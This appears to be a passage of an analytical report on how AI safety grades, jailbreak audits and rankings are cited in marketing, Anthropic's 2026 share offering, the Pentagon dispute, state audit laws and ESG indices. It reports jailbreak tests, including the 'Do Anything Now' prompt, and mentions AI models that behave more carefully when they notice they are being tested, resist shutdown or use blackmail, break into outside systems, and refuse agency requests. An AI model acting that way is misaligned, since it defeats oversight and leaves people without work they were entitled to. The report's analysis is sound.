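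Based on the last column, 25 of DeepSeek R1's 27 unsafe responses appear to have been responses to jailbreak prompts, although Lazzaro presents its 11% rate of unsafe responses as a result for the 200 prompts on sensitive topics. Excluding jailbreak prompts, R1 did slightly better than o1.

A model with a perfect score on 37 jailbreaks could still fail fairly often in use. One that failed against 8% of such attacks would have about one chance in twenty of resisting 37 in a row. Holistic AI also describes the jailbreaks as known exploits, including the widely shared "Do Anything Now" prompt, and developers can train a model to resist these. The audit counted only safe and unsafe responses, so a model that refused every request would presumably also have scored 100%.

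The claim became broader as it was repeated. Holistic AI's most exact statement is that Claude 3.7 was "the most secure AI model tested by Holistic AI in 2025 so far". Its library lists only two earlier audits from that year, of DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3. The title of its report includes the question "The Most Secure Model Yet?", which became a statement in Fortune's headline, softened by "suggests". Lazzaro warns that "security doesn't equal safety" and points out that Anthropic had just removed several voluntary safety commitments from its website, but later writes in the same article that "Anthropic may have the safest model".

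Anthropic does not appear to have used the result. Fortune quotes the company only about the missing commitments, and searches for an Anthropic page that cites the audit found none. Unlike in IBM's case, the publicity came from the auditor and the press. Anthropic does market its models on safety, promising "Industry-Leading Safety" in an information sheet for business customers. It supports the promise with its own safety measures and praise from a manager at GitLab, a software company, but cites no scorecard.

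### What later tests found

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not repeat its perfect score when the security company Lakera tested it with different attacks in May 2025. Lakera's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* gives the model a risk score of 31.54, on a scale where 0 means that no attack succeeded and 100 means that every attack did. The score for direct attempts to override its instructions was 56.7. Claude still ranked second of 14 models. A salesperson could have cited either test to call Claude one of the most secure models available, even though the second found several weaknesses.

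Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors have had mixed results, which depend heavily on how they are set up. SPLX's *We Red Teamed Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model failed more than half of the safety tests without a system prompt. With a carefully written one, its safety score rose from 49.9 to 100. In 2026 Cisco tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI with attacks spread over several messages. Some attacks succeeded against every model, including 7.89% of those against the most resistant, Nova 2 Lite.

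These companies sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit from finding weaknesses, just as Holistic AI benefited from an exciting headline. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that Anthropic itself found the model was more careful when it was "aware" of being evaluated. If a model behaves this way during such tests, its score will overstate how safely it behaves with customers.

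Anthropic now tests on a larger scale. It ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much more recent model, to look for misleading behavior alone, and had another AI model review them. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 was more honest than Sonnet 5 on most measures and names the exceptions. These are the developer's own tests and cover honesty rather than jailbreaks, so they neither confirm nor refute the 2025 audit.

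Models also need more security as they become more capable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require the company's stricter safeguards against catastrophic misuse and theft. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to launch with them. A grade that was adequate in March 2025 might therefore not be adequate for a later, more capable model.

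### How the claims could have been accurate

The table applies the four questions for judging a cited grade to the main claims.

| Claim | True? | Leaves out the level? | Stretches what the rater measured? | Implies adequacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's sponsored article, 2024 | Yes | No | Slightly | Slightly |
| Gauthier and Leist on the "top five rank" | Yes | Yes, 64% | Yes, from disclosure to critical work | Yes |
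| IBM Research on "responsible AI" | The score and rank are | No | Yes, from disclosure to responsibility | Yes, in the last line |
| Holistic AI's report | The narrow version is | No | Yes, from 237 prompts to security in general | Yes |
| Fortune's headline | Unproven | Yes, but the article gives it | Yes, from a few models to every model yet | Not in the headline |

Holistic AI gets a "yes" in the last column because it told businesses that they could deploy Claude 3.7 "with confidence", though it also advised them to keep monitoring the model. Holistic AI treated a limited result as a reason to trust a product in uses that nobody had tested, as Gauthier and Leist did with Granite.

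An accurate version of IBM's claim would fit on a product page: "In December 2025 Stanford researchers gave IBM 95 points out of 100 for what it disclosed about Granite 3.3, the highest score of 13 companies. The index does not assess whether a model is safe." IBM would lose little by adding the second sentence, because 95 is an excellent score for openness, which business customers want.

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 both resisted all 37 known jailbreaks in a test by Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing software. On 200 other prompts, Claude gave no unsafe responses and o1 gave five.

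## Investors: Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion from about 980 million shares at $83 each. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offering was the largest on record.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the share offering to investors, doesn't appear to mention that the company ranked first in the AI Safety Index.

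### Why a boast in a prospectus is risky

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. Most of that filing is the prospectus, which covers the company's business, finances and risks. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that the company cannot sell the shares or accept offers for them until the registration takes effect.

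Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026, published the filing on October 26, and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results. SEC staff review drafts before the public sees them, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that staff may ask a company to substantiate claims about its business.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, although investors who sue over a blog post usually do.

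If Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it ranked first of nine companies for safety, without mentioning its C+, the statement would have been true. But if a safety incident had later lowered the share price, buyers could have argued that the missing grade misled them. They might not have won, since they would have had to show that the grade was important to a reasonable investor. The same sentence would have carried much less legal risk on a product page.

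The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence, and that doing so set it apart from rivals. A prospectus is different, it says, because the company is legally liable for what it states there. Liability is a good reason to take a prospectus's boasts seriously, but a weaker reason to be impressed by its warnings. The warnings inform buyers and also protect the company, which is harder to sue over a danger it disclosed in advance.

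### What Anthropic claimed and what it warned of

Judging by press accounts, Anthropic made few comparative claims about safety in the filing. It described its approach as different from "that of a typical company". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* took this to suggest that Anthropic is best placed to deal with AI risk. That would be a claim to leadership, but it is the newspaper's reading, and "typical company" could refer to a rival AI developer or to a company in any other industry.

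Anthropic compares itself with competitors more clearly when it describes safety as a disadvantage. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's admission that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This wording makes it unlikely that Anthropic wanted to tell investors that the market rewards safety.

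Anthropic presents safety differently to customers than to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, describes how the company courts businesses by emphasizing its concern for safety, and its information sheet for them promises "Industry-Leading Safety". The contrast makes sense if customers see safety as a feature and investors see it partly as a cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, came to a similar view after reading the filing closely. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

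The table sets the company's claims beside its warnings. The warning about tests comes from the September draft.

| Subject | What Anthropic claims | What Anthropic warns |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It develops advanced AI for the benefit of humanity | It cannot assure investors that it will achieve this |
| Safeguards | Strict guardrails and restricted access block misuse | Safeguards may fail, and efforts to reduce the gravest risks may not succeed |
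| Pace | Frontier AI companies must invest in safety | Models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures |
| Testing | It studies and evaluates its models | Models may know that someone is testing them, a "significant limitation" on assessing their safety |

The risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from systems that people misuse or give too much autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned of models that resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, used 38 pages for its risk factors.

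But the page count is a poor measure of candor. The 93 pages also cover staff departures, data-center protests and other ordinary problems. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

The warning about testing also applies to the scorecards, which rely partly on such tests. The ranking might stay the same if models' ability to recognize tests raised every company's results equally, but if it helped the most capable models most, it would inflate the results of the top-ranked companies.

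Boston 25 News, CBS News, The New Republic and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) all discuss the filing in some detail, and none reports that Anthropic cited the AI Safety Index or any other outside safety rating. These are short articles about a very long document, so a passing reference could have gone unreported. A prominently displayed first-place ranking would have been harder to miss, especially for a columnist who counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose".

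*The New Republic*'s writer did cite an outside comparison, a March 2026 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused and the only one that tried to dissuade the user. The writer concludes that Claude is "a more responsible AI than its counterparts". One test of one kind of harm cannot support such a broad claim, but the writer does not treat the result as proof that Claude is safe enough, and calls for federal safety standards.

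### "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry"

Anthropic made its best-documented comparative claim from this period in a press statement. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy.

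The claim is probably true. Anthropic had the highest grade for its safety framework in that summer's AI Safety Index, though the grade was only a B-. The words "some of" also make the claim hard to refute, since a company in third place could say the same.

However, it does not address Coxon's criticism. He had said that neither company was acting responsibly, and Anthropic answered with a comparison, which does not show whether its own conduct is adequate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

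The company did not claim that its safeguards were sufficient. Its spokesperson acknowledged "unprecedented risks" and supported a way for the whole industry to slow the release of powerful models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) states that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

Chief executive Dario Amodei went further on the day the shares began trading, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message. The promise is about whether the systems are safe enough, and it does not mention competitors. It would have been more useful if he had said what evidence would justify that confidence and who would judge it.

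The promise also seems to conflict with the prospectus. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the industry's race on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless its models help build their successors. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that the company will hold back a particular model until it is ready. But if competitors keep releasing models while Anthropic waits, the promise conflicts with the filing, which describes falling behind as a danger to the business.

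### What analysts score

PitchBook, a research firm that covers private companies, had graded Anthropic months before the offering. In *Anthropic*, a note for investors, Rolfes (2026) gave the company 8.2 out of 10 for business quality, a weighted average of five other scores.

| Dimension | Weight | Anthropic's score | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Large business customers who keep spending |
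| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | A lead in coding and the cost of switching away |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | Legal structure and control |
| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Secure access to computing power |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Revenue relative to the money raised |

None of the five scores measures safety practice. The governance score is the easiest to mistake for a safety grade because the AI Safety Index also grades governance, partly on how a company treats whistleblowers. Rolfes instead asked whether Anthropic's legal structure was simple and who would control the company after the offering. He expected the prospectus to move the governance score to between 5.5 and 8.5. A 5.5 would have lowered the overall score by half a point, to 7.7.

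Rolfes lists Anthropic's legal duty to its mission under "structural risk". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. That duty may protect people outside the company, but shareholders face the risk that it might lead the company to give up some profit.

Safe Superintelligence, a startup that intends to build nothing except a safe superintelligence, ranks last in his comparison with a score of 2.3. It had no revenue. OpenAI scored 4.8. These results are sensible for a measure of business quality, and they show that such a measure has little to do with safety.

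At least one account of the AI Safety Index reached an investor audience. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index*, which lists a newsroom contact at Stocktwits, a social network for small investors, covered an earlier edition with seven companies. The full headline gives both the ranking and the verdict that companies are not doing enough, and the article lists every grade, with the company's stock symbol where it had one. It also reports that Stocktwits users were "bearish" on Anthropic and "extremely bearish" on OpenAI. Anthropic also ranked above OpenAI in the Index, but the article does not connect the users' mood to the grades, and neither company had shares that the public could buy at the time.

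The share price is also weak evidence that investors rewarded safety. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offering price, but buyers had just learned that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter.

### How a ranking can help an investor

Suppose an investor has decided to own shares in one AI developer. To choose between them, she needs to know which company is least likely to lose money through a safety failure. A ranking might help her do this, even without a threshold for adequate safety.

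The losses could be large. Anthropic warns of lawsuits, new regulation, damage to its reputation and the expense of withdrawing or retraining a model after release. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question for investors is how "model misbehavior" affects whether AI companies can grow. If a higher safety score means fewer failures, it is useful financial information even when every score is low. Some sustainability funds go further and have a policy of selecting the best company in each industry.

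It is uncertain whether safety scores predict failures. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in the summer 2026 Index, and both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. An investor who invested in the top two companies for their safety would not have avoided the year's most prominent failures. These incidents don't make the ranking worthless, because companies with more capable models may have more of them, and companies with poor monitoring may not notice or report theirs.

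A high rank also gives little protection against other companies' mistakes. Anthropic warns in the filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that harm Anthropic's business. To judge that risk, investors need to know how low the lowest scores are.

A safer company can still be a bad investment if its shares cost too much. Rolfes thought that a business with Anthropic's score might be worth $965 billion or as little as $550 billion, depending on its costs and future revenue.

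### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Even a ranking that predicted investors' losses perfectly would not measure the risk to everyone else, because shareholders can lose only the money they put in. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at $83 can lose at most $83, even if the company causes more damage than it is worth.

Let *V* be the value of the company, *H* the total harm from a disaster and *p* the chance that it happens. If the company had to compensate everyone harmed until its money ran out, its shareholders' expected loss would be *p* × min(*V*, *H*), while the expected harm would be *p* × *H*. Once *H* exceeds *V*, further harm doesn't increase the shareholders' loss.

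At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares. If a hypothetical disaster had a 2% chance of doing $15 trillion of damage and wiping out the company's value, the expected harm would be $300 billion, of which shareholders would bear $30 billion. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent $150 billion of expected harm but save shareholders only $15 billion. If it cost $20 billion, it would be well worth taking for the world but would leave shareholders worse off.

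Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged dangerous companies more. But Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The gap is widest for the worst outcomes. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if the company killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, and so can one choosing between Anthropic and Alphabet.

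Many investors own a little of almost everything. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, a major stock index, after 15 trading days. If it were added, funds that track the index would hold Anthropic alongside companies that its models might damage, so the funds' investors would have a financial reason to care about that damage. But these investors own every company in the index, so they can't use a safety ranking to choose among them. They would learn more about the risk they already hold from an absolute grade.

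### Shareholders who want higher standards

An investor can also use a scorecard to criticize a company. As a hypothetical example, a Meta shareholder could propose a resolution that cites the company's D+ in the AI Safety Index and asks the board to commission independent safety tests. A similar proposal at Alphabet could cite Google DeepMind's C. Citing these grades would be a fairer use of the Index than quoting a first-place rank without its grade.

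The resolution might not achieve much, because Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.4% of the votes at Meta, according to The New Republic, and could defeat it alone. Anthropic's seven founders have similar power because they jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, but thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

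A large minority vote can still embarrass a board into acting. But Meta's managers could respond by citing the same scorecard, in which the company had just risen from sixth place to fourth.

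## Lawmakers and public buyers

Governments regulate AI developers and buy from them, so a safety ranking could be useful to officials and to people trying to persuade them. Someone might cite a low grade to argue for regulation, a high rank to vouch for a company, or a rank to argue that voluntary measures are enough.

A near example of the first use appeared in the press, but no examples of the other two turned up. A search found no lawmakers who had cited the AI Safety Index, though one search cannot rule out that some have. It is also unknown whether consultation responses or tender documents cite rankings.

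### Low grades as an argument for regulation

Axios presented the Index's summer 2026 results as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. This is close to using low grades to argue for regulation, but Axios relied more on the companies' weakened pledges than on their grades.

A lawmaker who borrowed the argument would face some objections. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators also covers companies' engagement with safety regulation, so if a company got a lower grade for lobbying against regulation, citing that grade as a reason to regulate would be slightly circular. Opponents of regulation could also cite the Index, since Mistral came last despite being based in the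 European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. But one company is too small a sample to show that regulation fails to make companies safer.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, published by Sen. Adam Schiff's office in August 2026, senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a statutory process for evaluating frontier models, so that American companies and their customers would know the rules. In another letter, published by Sen. Katie Britt's office, two Republican and two Democratic senators compared system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to nutrition labels. A nutrition label tells shoppers how much salt a soup contains, which is more useful than knowing how its saltiness ranks against other soups.

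Opponents of regulation who think voluntary measures suffice could also cite the Index, arguing that publicity is already working. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. But his evidence is that more companies now answer the survey, which does not show that their models are safer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

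Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", as Lawfare reports. This led to a dispute because Anthropic wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

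After negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes, which allowed the department to bar its products from defense contracts. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the department's new name) that the restriction covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of such contracts. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

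Anthropic's outside supporters could have cited its safety record, since it had come first in the Winter 2025 edition of the Index. Judging by published summaries and press accounts, they made other arguments:

- The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology defended Anthropic's right to criticize the Pentagon, according to TribLive.
- More than 30 researchers from OpenAI and Google warned of damage to American competitiveness in AI, in a brief that TechRound quotes.
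- Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) concerned the procedures that Congress had set for using the supply-chain power.
- Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) called the designation a pretext for retaliation.
- The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, whose brief BCLP drafted, added harm to the free market and to taxpayers.

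Ranking first for safety would have been of little use to Anthropic in court. The judges had to decide whether Hegseth had acted within the two statutes and the Constitution, which doesn't depend on how Anthropic compares with OpenAI. The government's lawyers might even have welcomed the ranking, since they were arguing that Claude was too likely to refuse. A full brief might mention the ranking in passing, and it is unclear whether anyone in Congress cited it.

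In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", so the Washington court did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute also required hostile intent.

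The evidence in Washington was about Claude's behavior and Anthropic's terms. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court's majority found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. By November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

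There is no sign that Anthropic's rank affected the outcome, but its limits on military use clearly hurt it as a supplier. The Washington majority held that the government excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term, not because of its safety advocacy. The California judge thought the government was punishing that advocacy. Either way, Anthropic lost business because of a position it had taken on safety grounds. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same power against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

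The Pentagon wanted a model that would do whatever the law allowed, but the Index's reviewers wanted more limits. They objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and the institute told the company to set stronger safeguards for military use. No single safety score could have satisfied both the Pentagon and the reviewers.

### A ranking and a legal certificate

A driving license, like an absolute grade, depends on a fixed standard and not on other people's results. It also legally permits its holder to drive, which being the best learner in the class does not.

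Several recent measures could give AI companies credentials more like a license than a rank. Outside auditors appear in all four below.

| Measure | Which companies need an outside audit? | Main conditions for auditors | Legal advantage for a reviewed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | None | The state may designate those with proven expertise | An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit, but does not settle it |
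| California AB 1405 | None | Registration and independence rules from 2029 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Competence, and no financial interest in the developer | No protection for passing |
| White House accord | Its company signatories, by promise | Independence | None |

The advantage in SB 813 was once much larger. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version under which private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification could have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over harm. A later draft, which the California Assembly analyzed, would have set up a state commission on AI standards. The legislature dropped both ideas. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes the commission, but the enacted text below it does not, so the statute itself is the more reliable source.

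Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but their fee cannot depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and the agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria does not endorse any AI system.

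Only one sentence of the liability protection remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording covers having an audit and does not mention passing one. A developer would gain a small advantage by citing its audit as evidence of care, but the person suing could use the same audit against the developer if it had ignored a problem the auditor found. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, promotes the law more confidently, as a way to "help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial".

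Newsom also signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 before selling audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work, and each report must describe what the auditor did not assess and where the evidence had gaps. A ranking alone omits this information. The rules would probably not have applied to Holistic AI's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that test measured how the model answered prompts, not compliance with state law.

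Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. Its law covers developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty for violations, such as skipping the audit, at up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each one after that.

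A company could still pass an Illinois audit without being safe enough. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following that framework. A company with lenient thresholds might therefore pass while one with strict thresholds fails. The act's audit provisions give no immunity to a company that passes.

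The same act may restrict how developers use rankings. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose an Illinois official asked Anthropic how it manages catastrophic risk, and the company replied only that it ranks first of nine for safety. The official could argue that leaving out the company's D+ for existential safety was misleading. Anthropic could answer that the rank was accurate and that anyone could look up the grades. No court has tested this reading, since the act takes effect in January 2027.

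### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises with outside audits of very different quality.

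The accord doesn't require anything, so it probably would not excuse a company from the Illinois audit either. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires audits at least roughly as strict.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a post in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord's commitments "should give people more confidence" that each lab's technology will work as intended. This comes close to arguing that voluntary measures are enough, though he cited no ranking and did not say that laws were unnecessary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less warmly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

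A signature on the accord is a weaker credential than a rank in that it doesn't distinguish between the companies. Five of the six signatories appear in the summer 2026 Index, with grades from Anthropic's C+ to xAI's F, and all five can say they signed. A signature could become more informative if the companies publish their auditors' findings.

### Two ways to run a tender

A rank can help a public buyer choose between bidders, but it cannot show that any of them meets the buyer's needs. Suppose a city health department wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about medicines, and the three invented companies from the start of this report submit bids.

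In the first tender, the department awards up to 60 points for price and 40 for safety rank. A bidder's price points are 60 × (lowest price / its own price). With *n* bidders, the bidder ranked *r* gets 40 × (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1) points for safety.

| Bidder | Safety score | Price | Price points | Rank points | Total | Total if Cedar withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62 | $1.6 million | 37.5 | 40 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
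| Birch | 47 | $1.0 million | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Cedar | 30 | $1.2 million | 50 | 0 | 50 | – |

Birch wins. But if Cedar withdraws, Birch drops from second of three to last of two and loses its 20 rank points, so Alder wins. Cedar had no chance of winning, and the other two products haven't changed. The department could avoid this by using the safety scores instead of the ranks, but it would still compare bidders without checking whether any of their chatbots is safe enough.

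In the second tender, the department decides that dangerous answers must be rarer than 1 in 100. It tests each chatbot on 500 typical questions and rejects any that gives more than one dangerous answer. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% would have only about a 4% chance of passing. Alder gives one dangerous answer, Birch six and Cedar nine. Alder therefore wins, although it costs $600,000 more than Birch, which would have won the first tender. If Alder had given two dangerous answers, the department would have bought nothing, whereas the first tender always ends in a purchase if anyone bids.

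The second tender is harder to run because the department has to write realistic questions, pay experts to judge the answers, and defend its choice of 1%. It also has to make sure it is requiring the right thing. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was also a minimum requirement, and Anthropic could not have met it with a better safety score.

A strict minimum may also leave a buyer with no supplier. If a government required a B for Risk Assessment in the AI Safety Index, all nine companies would fail, since the top three have a C+. The government could then buy no model, or use one only for low-risk work such as drafting routine letters, with a person checking each letter.

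## The older case of "best in class" sustainability ratings

Investors faced the choice between a ranking and a minimum standard long before AI scorecards existed. Some funds refuse to hold any tobacco or weapons company. Others buy the best-rated companies in every industry, including tobacco, an approach they call "best in class". Both kinds of fund use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices, from carbon emissions to bribery policies. These ratings are more than 25 years old, so there is much more evidence about their effects than about those of AI scorecards.

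### How a tobacco company can lead

The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, launched in 1999, are the best-known example. RobecoSAM's *CSA Guide* (2016) explains how the Zurich investment firm chose companies for the World index. The firm invited the 2,500 largest listed companies to answer 80 to 120 questions, scored those it assessed from 0 to 100, and ranked them within their industries. The top 10% in each of 59 industries entered the index. RobecoSAM excluded no industry, so the top 10% of tobacco companies also entered. A later edition, S&P Global's *Measuring Intangibles*, has the same rules with 61 industries.

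At least half of each questionnaire was specific to the industry, and the weights also varied by industry. In a 2011 example, occupational health and safety counted for 5% of a bank's score but only 2% of a drug company's. An 80 for a bank is therefore not directly comparable to an 80 for a cigarette maker.

RobecoSAM had a good reason for this. A manufacturer can cut emissions from its factories and deliveries, while a bank affects the climate mostly through what it finances, so one set of questions would suit neither. The other main defense is that competing within an industry gives companies an incentive to improve. Prepoudis, RobecoSAM's chief executive, described the indices as an "effective engagement platform" for investors who want such improvement. Fixing methane leaks won't get an oil company into an index that excludes all oil companies, but it might if the company competes only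 with others in its industry.

This is a sensible argument for ranking companies within an industry, but coming first doesn't make a company sustainable. The ranking largely leaves out any harm that all the companies in an industry have in common, such as the harm from cigarettes when tobacco companies are ranked against each other.

### ExxonMobil stays and Tesla goes

The S&P 500 ESG Index is much less selective. In 2022 it held 308 companies, compared with 504 listings in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Dorn, Sánchez and Rowton (2022), in *The S&P 500 ESG Index*, explain how S&P chooses them:

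1. It excludes companies in certain businesses, such as tobacco production and controversial weapons, and those that breach United Nations principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption.
2. It excludes companies whose ESG scores are in the lowest quarter of their industry group worldwide.
3. In each industry group, it takes the remaining companies from the highest score down until they make up about 75% of the group's market value.

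Only the first step uses absolute standards. The table shows how the rules affected five companies in the April 2022 update.

| Company | Result | Reason | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | Stayed in | Passed the exclusions and ranked high enough for its group's target | Both |
| Chevron | Left | Score in the lowest quarter of its group | Relative |
| Tesla | Left | Score in the lowest quarter of its group | Relative |
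| Home Depot | Left | Eligible, but below the cut in step 3 | Relative |
| Philip Morris International | Stayed out | Makes tobacco products | Absolute |

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that "ESG is a scam", as Kerber and Jin (2022) reported for Reuters. He complained that S&P had rated Exxon among the ten best companies while leaving Tesla out. But S&P's list showed the index's ten largest members by market value, and a representative told Carrier Management (2022) that it was "not a ranking of best companies by ESG score". S&P compared Exxon only with other energy companies, and Tesla only with makers of cars and car parts.

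Tesla's history is a better example of how membership can hide a low score. It had joined the index only a year earlier, mainly because of its size, despite scoring 22 out of 100 and ranking last of the five companies in its group. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Tesla’s Standing in the S&P 500 ESG Index* (2021) explains that the other four made up only 25% of the group's market value. Adding Tesla raised the included share to 100%, which was closer to the target of 75%.

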